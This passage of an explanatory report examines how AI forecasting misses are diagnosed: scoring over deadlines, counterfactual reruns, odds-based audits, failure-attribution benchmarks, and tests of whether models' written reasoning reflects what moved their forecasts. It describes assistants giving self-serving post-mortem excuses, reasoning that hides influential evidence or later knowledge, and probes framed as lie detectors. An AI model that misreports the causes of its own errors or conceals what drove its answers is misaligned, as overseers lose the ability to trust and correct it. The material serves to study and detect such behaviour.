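If the assistant had also recorded 88% for a cut by 31 July, it would have given July itself 88 − 80 = 8%. Once June had passed without a cut, only 20% of the original probability would have been left, so the chance of a cut in July would have been 8/20, or 40%. By the assistant's own figures, a bank that had held off in June would probably hold off in July too, so the assistant couldn't claim that it was right about the cut and wrong only about the month. If it had recorded 99% for a cut by 31 July, the same calculation would give 19/20, or 95%, and the excuse would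 be a good one, although the June forecast would still score 0.64.

An assistant that recorded no July figure can supply a convenient one afterwards. It could use a formula from the instructions printed in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on a forecasting agent. The formula assumes a constant rate and gives the chance of something happening in the next t years as 1 − exp(−kt/n), where k is the number of times it has happened in n years. A rate that gives 80% over the 30 days of June gives about 96% by the end of July. If June passes without the event, the same rate gives about 80% for July, twice what the assistant in the example had recorded. A constant rate makes little sense for a bank that decides at scheduled meetings, but without recorded dates, nobody could show that the assistant hadn't been thinking that way in June.

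The remedy is to record probabilities for several dates at the start, as with Tetlock's 5-, 10- and 25-year questions. Lehmann (2025) also recommends this in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. A scoring rule can then give fair credit for being nearly on time. The continuous ranked probability score, analysed in *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026), works like a Brier score added up over every moment in the period. A forecaster who expected an event in June is penalised for 24 extra days if it comes on 24 July, and for every extra day until the end of the period if it never comes.

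A cut by 30 June is also a cut by 31 July, so the probability for the later date must be at least as high. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes contradictions between such forecasts as the norm when a language model answers related questions separately. Its example is a candidate with a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Developers can find these contradictions before any outcome is known. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculate the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. They found substantial incoherence on questions about stock returns, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

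With enough recorded dates, calibration can test the excuse that a forecast was wrong only about timing. When a deadline passes and the assistant's figures imply a 40% chance that the event will happen in the following month, it should happen in that month about 40% of the time. If it happens only 15% of the time, the assistant habitually expects things too early, and being "right eventually" doesn't excuse that error.

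Human forecasters seem to overestimate the chance that an event will happen before a deadline. Hoga and Lehmann compared two kinds of question on Metaculus. When an event had a scheduled date, such as an election, forecasts of 25% came true 23.2% of the time. When the event could happen at any moment before a deadline, they came true only 17.1% of the time. The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared forecasts of both kinds by the same person. They attribute it to impatience. Metaculus scores a forecast soon after the event happens, or after the deadline if it doesn't, so people who prefer early rewards gain by overstating the chance of an early event. An AI assistant may not have this motive, but it will copy the bias if it copies the crowd's forecasts.

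Anyone checking for this tilt should leave out questions whose deadlines haven't passed, even if they have already resolved. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time but usually can't resolve No until 2030, so early Yes answers pile up in the record. Lehmann found only 35 such questions among 2,018 on Metaculus, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. Including these questions makes an assistant that expects everything too soon look better than it is.

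### Is a track record enough?

If a record can expose false claims of bad luck and bad timing, perhaps nobody needs the explanations. Grimmer and colleagues quote the political scientist James Campbell, who holds that the "ultimate standard" for any forecast must be its accuracy. On this view, a post-mortem is an account given after the event by someone with a stake in how it is judged, while a proper score depends only on what the forecaster said and what happened. A treasurer choosing between two assistants would do well to use Campbell's standard, as would anyone whose assistant explains its misses in ways that don't fit its record.

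Records can take a long time to become informative. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, for a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. It would take 2,588 years to distinguish an ideal forecaster, who knows that the favourite has an 89% chance, from a rival who always says 85%. AI assistants build up records much faster, at least on questions that resolve quickly, but their records on rare events grow just as slowly. Thousands of forecasts about one economy in one year may also amount to only a few independent tests. Forecasts that depend on a condition, like the company forecasts Mantic's agent made under fifty scenarios, can't be scored if the condition is never met.

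Even a long record doesn't show a developer what to change. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open-weight language model on about 7,000 resolved questions, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had an average Brier score of 0.1648, compared with 0.1653 for the copy trained on a logarithmic score and 0.1861 for the untrained model. The two trained copies scored almost the same, but they seem to have improved in different ways. Using the bias, information and noise model, Turtel and colleagues estimated that the first improved largely by using more information, and that noise reduction contributed little to its improvement but much more to the second's. The experiment used a single base model and dataset, though this difference held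 up when they repeated both training runs with other random seeds.

The two copies need different treatment. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A developer could therefore expect to gain more by averaging repeated forecasts from the first copy than from the second, which is already less noisy. The developer couldn't learn this from either copy's overall score. The finer analysis identifies the kind of error, but not whether it came from a broken search tool, a misread resolution rule or a habit of copying the market.

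## How can anyone find out what caused a miss?

Someone who asks why a forecast missed may want to know what happened in the world that the forecast didn't allow for, or what in the forecaster produced the number. In the central bank example, the jump in the oil price might explain why the bank waited until July, but not why the assistant said 80% two weeks before the jump.

The two questions need different evidence. An analyst who wants to know why the bank waited can read what its officials said afterwards, but can't replay June with cheaper oil to see whether the bank would have cut. The assistant is easier to investigate, because a developer can rerun it on the same evidence without its first answer affecting the second.

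### Running the forecast again

In a counterfactual rerun, the developer restores the model version, instructions and search results that the assistant had on 1 June, then changes one input and has the assistant forecast again. If deleting the inflation figure lowers the forecast from 80% to 75%, the figure had added five percentage points.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an AI agent's failure on something in its history should have run an experiment like this or used a method that such experiments have validated. They describe four ways to alter what the agent sees. In the central bank forecast, a developer could correct the inflation figure, attribute the same figure to a different source, replace it with irrelevant text of the same length, or insert new text. The irrelevant text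 is a useful control because shortening the material might itself change the answer.

Restoring the original conditions is difficult because a saved copy can leave out part of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of an agent's task at 24 points and later resumed from the saved copies, with tools that failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. Runs resumed from the same state always agreed with one another, which made the copies look faithful, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate. The copies lacked the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every resumed run matched the original. A fixed program made the agent's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same fault would affect a language model.

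In forecasting, the first step is to rerun the assistant with nothing changed. If it now gives 75% with the inflation figure in place, getting 75% without the figure is no evidence that the figure caused the miss.

A rerun after resolution also has to hide the outcome from the assistant, since the web now contains news of the July cut. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) let agents search the web as if it were still 1 July 2026. They limited the search engine to earlier dates, but their screening still rejected 16% of about 300,000 pages for disclosing later information. An old address can lead to an updated page. Developers can avoid this problem by saving the original search results.

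### AuditForecast, a forecast in separate parts

When an assistant weighs its evidence in prose, even a reader with the full text can't tell how much each piece of evidence contributed to the final probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a system that makes the agent build its probability from separate, recorded parts.

The calculation uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. Each piece of evidence gets a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, a ratio of 1/2 halves them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them alone. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

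final odds = base odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

To turn the result back into a probability, the system divides the odds by one plus the odds.

One of the questions was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent began with a base probability from a standard model of share prices. The last overnight price was $296.71 and a typical daily move was about 1.5%, which gave a 23.6% chance of closing above $300, or odds of 0.308. It then looked for relevant facts that this model ignores, and found three:

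| Factor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Stock index futures had fallen overnight | 0.85 |
| The shares had passed $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once | 0.78 |
| Apple had reported strong earnings and a $100 billion share buyback | 1.12 |

Multiplying everything gives odds of 0.229, or a probability of 19%. The shares closed below $300. Three research agents that wrote ordinary prose reports had given 75%, 45% and 43%. Cao and colleagues chose this example to showcase their system, but it also did better in wider tests. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the model GPT-5.4 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1225 with AuditForecast and 0.1342 with an ordinary search-and-reason method, while the market's own odds scored 0.1494.

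Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Two articles about the same speech are one piece of evidence, and an agent that counts both will apply its ratio twice. AuditForecast tells the agent to merge factors with a common cause and drop any that the base probability already covers. Merging mattered for 43% of the events in one test. On those events, the agent kept an average of 1.12 factors and had a Brier score of 0.088 with the independence check, compared with 2.62 factors and a score of 0.104 without it.

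Cao and colleagues also tried simply asking the agent for a list of weighted evidence, which worked less well. The agent nearly always started from 50%, without giving a reason, and added or subtracted its weights. When such a forecast misses, nobody can tell whether the starting point, the choice of evidence or the weights were at fault.

### What the audit found

After a question resolves, a language model with web search reconstructs what happened between the forecast and the resolution. It judges whether each factor pushed the forecast in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. It also lists important drivers that the agent missed and notes whether the agent could have found evidence of each one when it made the forecast. An excuse like "nobody could have seen it coming" holds only if the agent could not have found such evidence.

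Cao and colleagues report that when GPT-5.4 answered questions about share prices, the auditor found 73% of the factors' directions correct and 66% of their sizes reasonable. When the agent got a size wrong, it overstated the factor much more often than it understated it. It included most of the drivers for which evidence was available but missed a fair number.

The agent missed some outcomes even though it had found relevant news. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad rise in share prices before 22 April, and the agent's search summaries often mentioned it. Yet only about half of its forecasts for that day included a factor for the ceasefire. When a summary mentioned the ceasefire but the forecast left it out, "I lacked the information" would have been a false excuse, and anyone with the saved summaries could have shown that.

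The auditor is the weak point. It is a language model that knows the outcome, which may distort its verdicts, and its reconstruction of events may be wrong. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) had models build similar reconstructions for a different set of forecasting questions and paid people to check 492 of the events in them. The checkers accepted 68.3%, rejected 23.0% for factual errors, and couldn't settle the rest. The most common error was citing a source that didn't support the event, but 26 of the events appeared to be invented. AuditForecast's auditor may be more reliable, but its percentages need a human check before anyone treats them as precise.

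Even a perfect auditor would sometimes mark sound reasoning as wrong, because it judges a direction by whether the factor turned out to have the effect the agent expected, and good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. For example, falling futures are a sensible reason to doubt that a share price will rise, even on a day when the market recovers by noon. The audit can also establish that the ceasefire mattered to share prices, but it doesn't show how far the forecast would have moved, because it doesn't run the agent again with the ceasefire included. The results come from one model's forecasts of share prices, all made within a week of resolution.

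### Taking the central bank forecast apart

Suppose that the assistant had built its June forecast in this way. It took a base probability of 60% from the market, which is odds of 1.5. A speech by the bank's governor hinted at lower rates, and the assistant gave it a ratio of 2. The inflation figure was encouraging and got 4/3. The result was

1.5 × 2 × 4/3 = 4,

or 80%.

Suppose also that the assistant overlooked the minutes of the bank's previous meeting, released in late May, in which most members said they wanted to wait for more data. An analyst judges that such minutes are four times as likely when no June cut is coming as when one is, so their ratio is 1/4.

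| Version of the forecast | Odds | Probability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the assistant made it | 4 | 80% | |
| Without the inflation figure | 3 | 75% | −5 |
| With the minutes | 1 | 50% | −30 |
| Without the figure and with the minutes | 0.75 | 43% | −37 |

If the assistant blames bad data, it names something that did move the forecast. But the incorrect figure accounts for five points, and the minutes the assistant overlooked account for 30. The larger failure was the assistant's, because those minutes were available to it.

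The five points depend on what "without the bad data" means. It could mean deleting the figure, but the assistant's complaint is that the figure was wrong, so replacing it with the revised one might be a fairer test. If the revised figure had been mild evidence against a cut, with a ratio of 3/4, the forecast would have been 69%, and bad data would account for 11 points, still much less than the minutes. In an honest post-mortem, the assistant should say which comparison it is making.

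So far this is only arithmetic on the assistant's own report, and it assumes that the ratios would stay the same. But the assistant may have settled on 80% first and chosen ratios that produced it. If a developer then removed the inflation figure, the assistant might simply raise the speech's ratio from 2 to 8/3 and arrive at 80% again. The developer can't tell this from the report, but could find out by rerunning the assistant without the figure. The ratio of 1/4 for the minutes is also just the analyst's opinion until someone gives the minutes to the assistant and sees what it forecasts.

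A single rerun may not be enough, because models vary from run to run. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 forecast 50 questions five times each, the standard deviation of its answers to a question averaged about four points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly six points. One pair of runs would easily reveal an effect of 30 points, but it couldn't distinguish five points from noise. Ten runs of each version would bring the standard error of the difference down to about 1.8 points. (Their runs repeated the search each time, so reruns on saved results may vary less.)

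### Why the effects need not add up

In the table, the two changes move the forecast by 5 and 30 points separately but by 37 together, because multiplying the odds by the same ratio moves a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Removing the inflation figure takes five points off a forecast of 80% but seven off a forecast of 50%. The effects add up exactly if the analyst measures them in log odds, though few users think in those units.

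A two-point gap hardly matters, but the gap can be much larger when causes overlap. Suppose the assistant's search had found two reports of the governor's speech, and the assistant sensibly counted them once. If the developer deletes either report, the forecast stays at 80% because the other still contains the news. Deleting both lowers it to 67%. Someone who tested the reports one at a time would conclude that the speech had no influence.

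The opposite can happen too. Suppose the minutes record that the bank will wait for the next wage report, and a separate calendar lists that report for 3 July. Neither document alone rules out a June cut, but together they nearly do, so it makes little sense to ask which one the assistant should have found.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among causes that interact. The method averages each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. In the table, the inflation figure is worth 5 points if the developer removes it first and 7.1 if the developer adds the minutes first, so its share is 6.1. The minutes get 31.1, and the shares now add up to the full 37. In a simulated case with a known answer, Shah's method gave two interacting steps almost equal credit and a third, irrelevant step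 almost none.

With ten inputs, computing exact Shapley values would take several runs for each of the 1,024 combinations of present and absent inputs, so Shah's method estimates the values from a sample. A Shapley value also doesn't show some things a developer may want to know, for example that either report of the speech would have been enough. For most misses, reporting what happened in each rerun is probably more useful than giving every cause a percentage.

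### Can a model find the cause by reading the log?

Developers often skip the rerun and ask another model to find the faulty step in the log of a failed run. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from AI agents that write code, play text games or handle customer requests, so it applies to forecasting only by analogy. An agent's run resembles a forecast in that later steps depend on earlier ones and a mistake may not show until the end.

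Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading a log can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a study of multi-agent systems that lists poor verification among the reasons for failure, while noting that it "appear[s] frequently even in successful runs". Their own example comes from a collection of attacks on AI agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled test cases used that route, so the figure doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous. Similarly, finding that an assistant cited market odds in most of its misses wouldn't show that the odds caused the misses, because it may have cited them just as often in its hits.

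To measure how well models read logs, researchers need failures with a known cause. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) created them by replaying each successful run exactly up to some step, then planting an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the team kept a run only if the planted error made it fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave three models 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games in 30 steps. GPT-4.1 picked the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, so the models can find errors, but a developer who relied on them would often repair the wrong step. Without the agent's written reasoning, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points.

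Xu and Gao also found a flaw in the test. A simple program that reads the words of each step in isolation found the planted error in all 311 runs, so planted errors are evidently worded differently from ordinary steps. The agent's recorded reasoning also nearly always stopped at the error, an accident of how the researchers had made the runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the correct answers had learned to find where the text stopped. They scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs "nearly saturated", but a near-perfect score on such runs may reflect the same shortcuts.

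Natural failures don't have this giveaway. In a second benchmark, Xu and Gao compared errors that researchers had planted with errors that agents had made unaided. The word-reading program found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. These figures are rough, because there were only 55 natural failures and most came from a different kind of task than the planted ones. They still suggest that developers should be careful about using planted errors to train a model to explain its forecasting misses, because the model may learn to recognise the planting.

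Many failures have no single faulty step to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step, after which the goal was out of reach, in only 11.1% of failures on the τ-bench benchmark. In another collection of 143 runs, 81.1% contained more than one labelled error, and the average was about four. A forecasting miss may well have several causes too, such as a stale search result, a misread rule and an overconfident ratio that each contribute a few points.

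Letting the judge run code and tests, instead of only reading, can help. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system in which a model investigates failed coding tasks this way. Its best configuration agreed with human labels nearly as well as people agreed with each other (0.833 against 0.929, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although not every model benefited from the extra access. The weaker models tended to blame the task for failures that were the agent's fault, much as the assistant blames the statistics office.

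### What outside analysts find behind AI forecasting misses

Wang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a large set of reruns in forecasting. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Eight models answered the questions without any search, with an archive of old news, with a screened web search, and with both. Comparing a model's answers across these settings shows how the search results changed its forecast.

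One question, almost the reverse of the central bank example, asked whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Without search, the models gave a hold a 60% to 83% chance, based on the long run of earlier holds. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote, that the governor had given guidance and that inflation was speeding up. Every model's forecast fell to 30% or lower, and the bank raised its rate. The published evidence made a difference of at least 30 points, as the minutes did in the invented example.

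Search didn't always help. Wang and colleagues counted a question as a failure when the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. With search, 41 questions stopped failing and 11 started failing, while 76 failed either way. Not all 76 failures are mistakes, since well-calibrated forecasts also miss sometimes. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read the records of selected questions and described three kinds of error.

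The first is trusting a specific rumour over a newer official statement. The models had to forecast whether India's space agency would launch a planned uncrewed test flight by 15 September. With only the news archive, no model gave a launch more than a 40% chance. With only web search, four models gave it between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window from social media, although the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end of 2026 or later. The flight didn't launch in time. The forecasts rose when the search source changed, which supports the diagnosis.

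Models can also follow a consensus that is wrong. They gave probabilities of 72% to 99% that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Wang and colleagues blame the public consensus that the searches returned, but the models were just as wrong without search. The retrieved forecasts may have reinforced the error, but removing them wouldn't have prevented it. Some models did find more pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities.

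The last kind of error is applying a true fact to the wrong case. Because a gold coin with Donald Trump's likeness would take months to produce, the models forecast that the US Mint wouldn't release any coin with his likeness by 15 September. But the Mint released a $1 coin on a fast schedule that it hadn't announced. A post-mortem could accurately describe the schedule as unforeseeable, but it should also acknowledge that the forecast relied on evidence about a different coin.

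The three cases above are from eight that the researchers traced, and they don't show how common each error is. None of the three is about finance, although seven of the 11 questions that search spoiled were.

A lack of information will often be the wrong explanation for a miss. Chi and colleagues tested six models on past questions and found that search raised the share of correct answers from 58.7% to 68.8%. But when the models searched and still got the answer wrong, 61.5% of their sources were relevant by the researchers' measure, close to the 63.7% behind right answers. As with the forecasts that left out the Iran ceasefire, many of these misses seem to have happened after the model had found something useful.

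A model without search relies on its memory, which may be wrong. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models about past events as well as future ones. For each forecasting question, they picked the ten most similar past questions and checked whether the model recalled those outcomes correctly, partly, wrongly or not at all. Wrong memories were associated with worse forecasts, about three times as strongly as missing memories were. On average, a model's squared error was about 0.04 higher when it misremembered two of the ten outcomes than when it recalled those two with some wrong details.

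Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that models would forecast better if developers reduced false memories before adding more knowledge, but their data show only that false memories and bad forecasts occur together. As they acknowledge, thin training data on a subject could cause both, in which case correcting the memories wouldn't help much. A counterfactual rerun could settle the matter for a particular forecast. The developer would give the model the true outcomes of the ten past events and see whether its probability changed.

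## Does an AI forecaster's written reasoning show what moved its forecast?

Rerunning a forecast takes time and requires the original model and search results, so most post-mortems will start from the written reasoning saved with the forecast. Some systems already learn from this reasoning. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model makes a second attempt once the outcome is known. The system compares that attempt with the saved reasoning and stores the differences as lessons for later questions. If the saved reasoning misrepresents what moved the forecast, the lessons may be wrong too.

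The amount an assistant writes about a piece of evidence is a poor guide to how much that evidence moved its forecast. In the central bank example, its reasoning might discuss the inflation figure for three paragraphs and mention the market odds once. A reader would probably blame the figure, even if the odds influenced the forecast more. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a shortcut. Information should pass from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, but it can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer, and the written reasoning looks just as plausible.

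The saved text may not be the full reasoning. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), in March 2026 DeepSeek's app showed users the model's raw reasoning, while Anthropic's app showed them a summary, with the raw version available only to developers.

### Taking news articles away

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on a forecasting model. The model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained by reinforcement learning to forecast. For each question, the model gives a short answer, such as the court where a hearing will take place, and the probability that this answer is right. The prompt usually includes a few news articles.

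The researchers took 354 questions and removed the articles one at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs, each made up of an original prompt and the same prompt with one article missing. They ran every prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. If the average moved by more than five percentage points, they counted the article as influential.

They then measured whether the reasoning had changed too. Two runs on the same prompt never produce identical text, so they first measured how similar the three original runs were to one another, using shared words and shared sequences of characters. They then compared the original runs with the runs without the article in the same way. For example, if the original runs score 0.50 against one another and 0.46 against the new ones, removing the article changed the reasoning by 0.04 more than chance would. If the second score is 0.50 or higher,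 the reasoning has not changed by this measure.

Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five points in 460 pairs. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning showed no change. Across all 1,303 pairs, larger shifts in the forecast were only weakly associated with larger changes in the text, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (1 means the two always rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated).

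Some of those 107 cases may be noise. Sarfati and colleagues planned to check that the shifts were larger than the ordinary variation between runs, but they report no figure. In the tests of AuditForecast, GPT-5.4's forecasts varied by about four points from run to run. If the Eternis model varied as much, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and chance alone would push about 160 of 1,303 pairs past the five-point threshold. In perhaps half of those, the text would also happen to show no change, which would be enough to produce most of the 107 cases. This estimate is rough because the four-point figure comes from a different model and different questions. But 460 pairs passed the threshold, far more than 160, so many of the removals probably did move the forecast.

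Measuring similarity also can't establish whether the original reasoning mentioned the article. The reasoning might cite it in one sentence, and a similarity measure could easily miss the loss of one sentence from a long text. The wording could also change a great deal when the article is removed, even if the original reasoning never mentioned it. So the 23% is not the share of influential articles that a reader of the original reasoning would have missed. The test also measures influence only by changes in the stated probability, so it would record no effect if removing an article made the model name a different court with the same confidence.

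### Planting a false article

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, as evidence for each of 489 questions. A Claude model then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the article.

| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Article swayed the forecast | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Article did not sway the forecast | 14.7% | 1.6% |

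The model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence, and its written reasoning usually disclosed this. There were only 12 questions where an article moved the forecast and the reasoning didn't mention it. The scoring was slightly generous, because a question counted as "mentioned" if any of its three runs cited the article. Among individual runs where the article moved the forecast, 3.8% left it out.

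Among the questions where the false article swayed the forecast, the reasoning failed to mention it in 2.9%, while 23% of the removals of real articles that changed the forecast left the reasoning unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues warn that these rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of questions and the second a share of pairs of prompts. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model hides the influence of real articles about eight times as often as that of false ones.

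The tests also use different criteria for the reasoning. It needs to mention a planted article only once, but after an article is removed, its overall wording has to change more than it does between ordinary runs. A model could therefore cite every influential article faithfully and still sometimes fail the removal test.

False articles written to mislead also differ from real ones because they usually contradict the rest of the evidence, so a model that follows one has a conflict to explain. Real articles tend to overlap, like the two reports of the governor's speech. If one is removed, the model can write much the same paragraph from the other, though its confidence may fall.

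A fairer comparison would check whether the original reasoning cited each real article that moved the forecast. Until someone does that, the planting result is the better guide to whether this model mentions a conspicuous source. The removal result is a reason for caution about ordinary evidence, where several sources each contribute a little.

### Knowledge that the reasoning leaves out

Evidence that a model learned in training can also influence its forecast, and deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models, most of them much larger than the Eternis one, to forecast events that had already happened. Some of the outcomes were in the models' training data. The researchers told the models to use only information available before 1 January 2023, then checked the reasoning for references to anything later.

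About 98% of the reasoning passed this check. Yet the models still did much better on questions whose outcomes they had seen than on other questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. Models trained to reason at length had slightly cleaner reasoning than the others but a larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

To check whether the unseen questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, did worse, at 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that neither had seen. DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on the late-2024 questions most likely came from outcomes in its training data.

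The models were told not to use later knowledge, so it is less surprising that they didn't mention it than it would be in an ordinary forecast. But the result is a problem for anyone who reruns an old forecast with a newer model. The newer model may give a better probability and a sensible argument from old evidence. The developer may then conclude that the original assistant should have reasoned that way, even though the improvement may have come from knowing the outcome.

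### What probes picked up

If the written reasoning is incomplete, the model's internal state might be more informative. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on thousands of the Eternis model's runs, each labelled by whether its answer was right. The probes could then estimate how likely an answer was to be right. Training the probes did not change the forecasting model.

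They then compared a probe's estimate before and after each removal or planting. Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the shift in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the text showed no change, the probe's estimate moved in the right direction 78.5% of the time. Its average shift in those cases was 6.5 points, versus 8.8 points in comparable cases where the text did change.

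Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong. They trained it to recognise right answers, not concealment, and it doesn't identify the article responsible for a shift. It also adds less to a rerun than the name suggests, because the stated probability had already shown a change in all 107 cases. The correlations of 0.565 and 0.215 aren't quite comparable, since only the first includes the planted articles. If some of the 107 shifts were noise between runs, the probe may have picked up the same noise.

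Probes may be more useful on a single forecast, where there is no second run to compare. The Eternis model's answers were right only 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The probe's estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the model's own. A developer could use such a probe to flag a forecast as overconfident before the question resolves.

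This doesn't show that the model's activations held information missing from its stated confidence. The probe was trained on thousands of resolved questions, and it was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Simply adjusting the model's stated probabilities to fit the same outcomes might have achieved much of the same improvement. The evidence is stronger for a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe rated a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence, so its activations contained useful information that its stated probabilities lacked. The comparison doesn't show whether the model could have put that information into words, which bears on whether a bad post-mortem is a lie or a sincere rationalization.

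### Was the answer settled before the reasoning began?

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning produced the answer at all. They gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. On 67% of 302 test questions, this answer matched the one it gave most often when it could reason freely. On two sets of questions from other news sources, the figures were 64% and 56%. Some of the mismatches may be due to chance, because even two batches of ordinary runs wouldn't always have the same most common answer.

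The model's confidence hardly depended on its reasoning. Across questions, its average confidence with reasoning and its average confidence without it had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, it corrected the answer after reasoning 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

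For those questions, a post-mortem that blames a mistake in the fourth paragraph of the reasoning has probably misidentified the cause, because the model would have given the same answer without writing any reasoning. But matching answers don't prove that the reasoning served no purpose. A person can guess correctly and then check the guess, and the check would have mattered if it had failed. On the remaining third of questions, the model's final answer usually differed from its immediate one.

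This seems to carry over to stronger models more on some tasks than on others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On multiple-choice questions that mostly required recall, probes and forced answers revealed the final choice long before the text did. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the start. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state moved toward the answer together, as expected if the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS.

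An ordinary forecast could resemble either kind of question. Estimating a share price from its volatility takes several steps of calculation, while other forecasts can be made by copying the market odds. The Eternis results look more like those for the recall questions, but they come from a small model answering short factual questions from supplied articles, so they don't show what a leading assistant does when it builds a probability from scenarios.

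Boppana and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it was reconsidering or had noticed a mistake, the doubt was often real. Such passages were more than twice as common in responses where the probe was less than fully confident. But they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's estimate, so a reader can't use them to tell when the estimate changed.

### Can a reader pick out the step that mattered?

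Even if the reasoning did shape the answer, a reader still has to find the important part. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems with small models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stopped a response after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that frequency by more than about ten percentage points.

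At two steps in one geometry solution, the model wondered whether it had made an error, and a reader would struggle to tell from the wording alone which step affected the result. One had no effect, while the other exposed a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions mattered. Language models that read the solutions were poor at finding these steps, and on the main test the best score was about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training a model to find them helped, mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When the better trained models picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% of the picked steps mattered in solutions with wrong answers, but no more than 16% did in solutions with correct answers.

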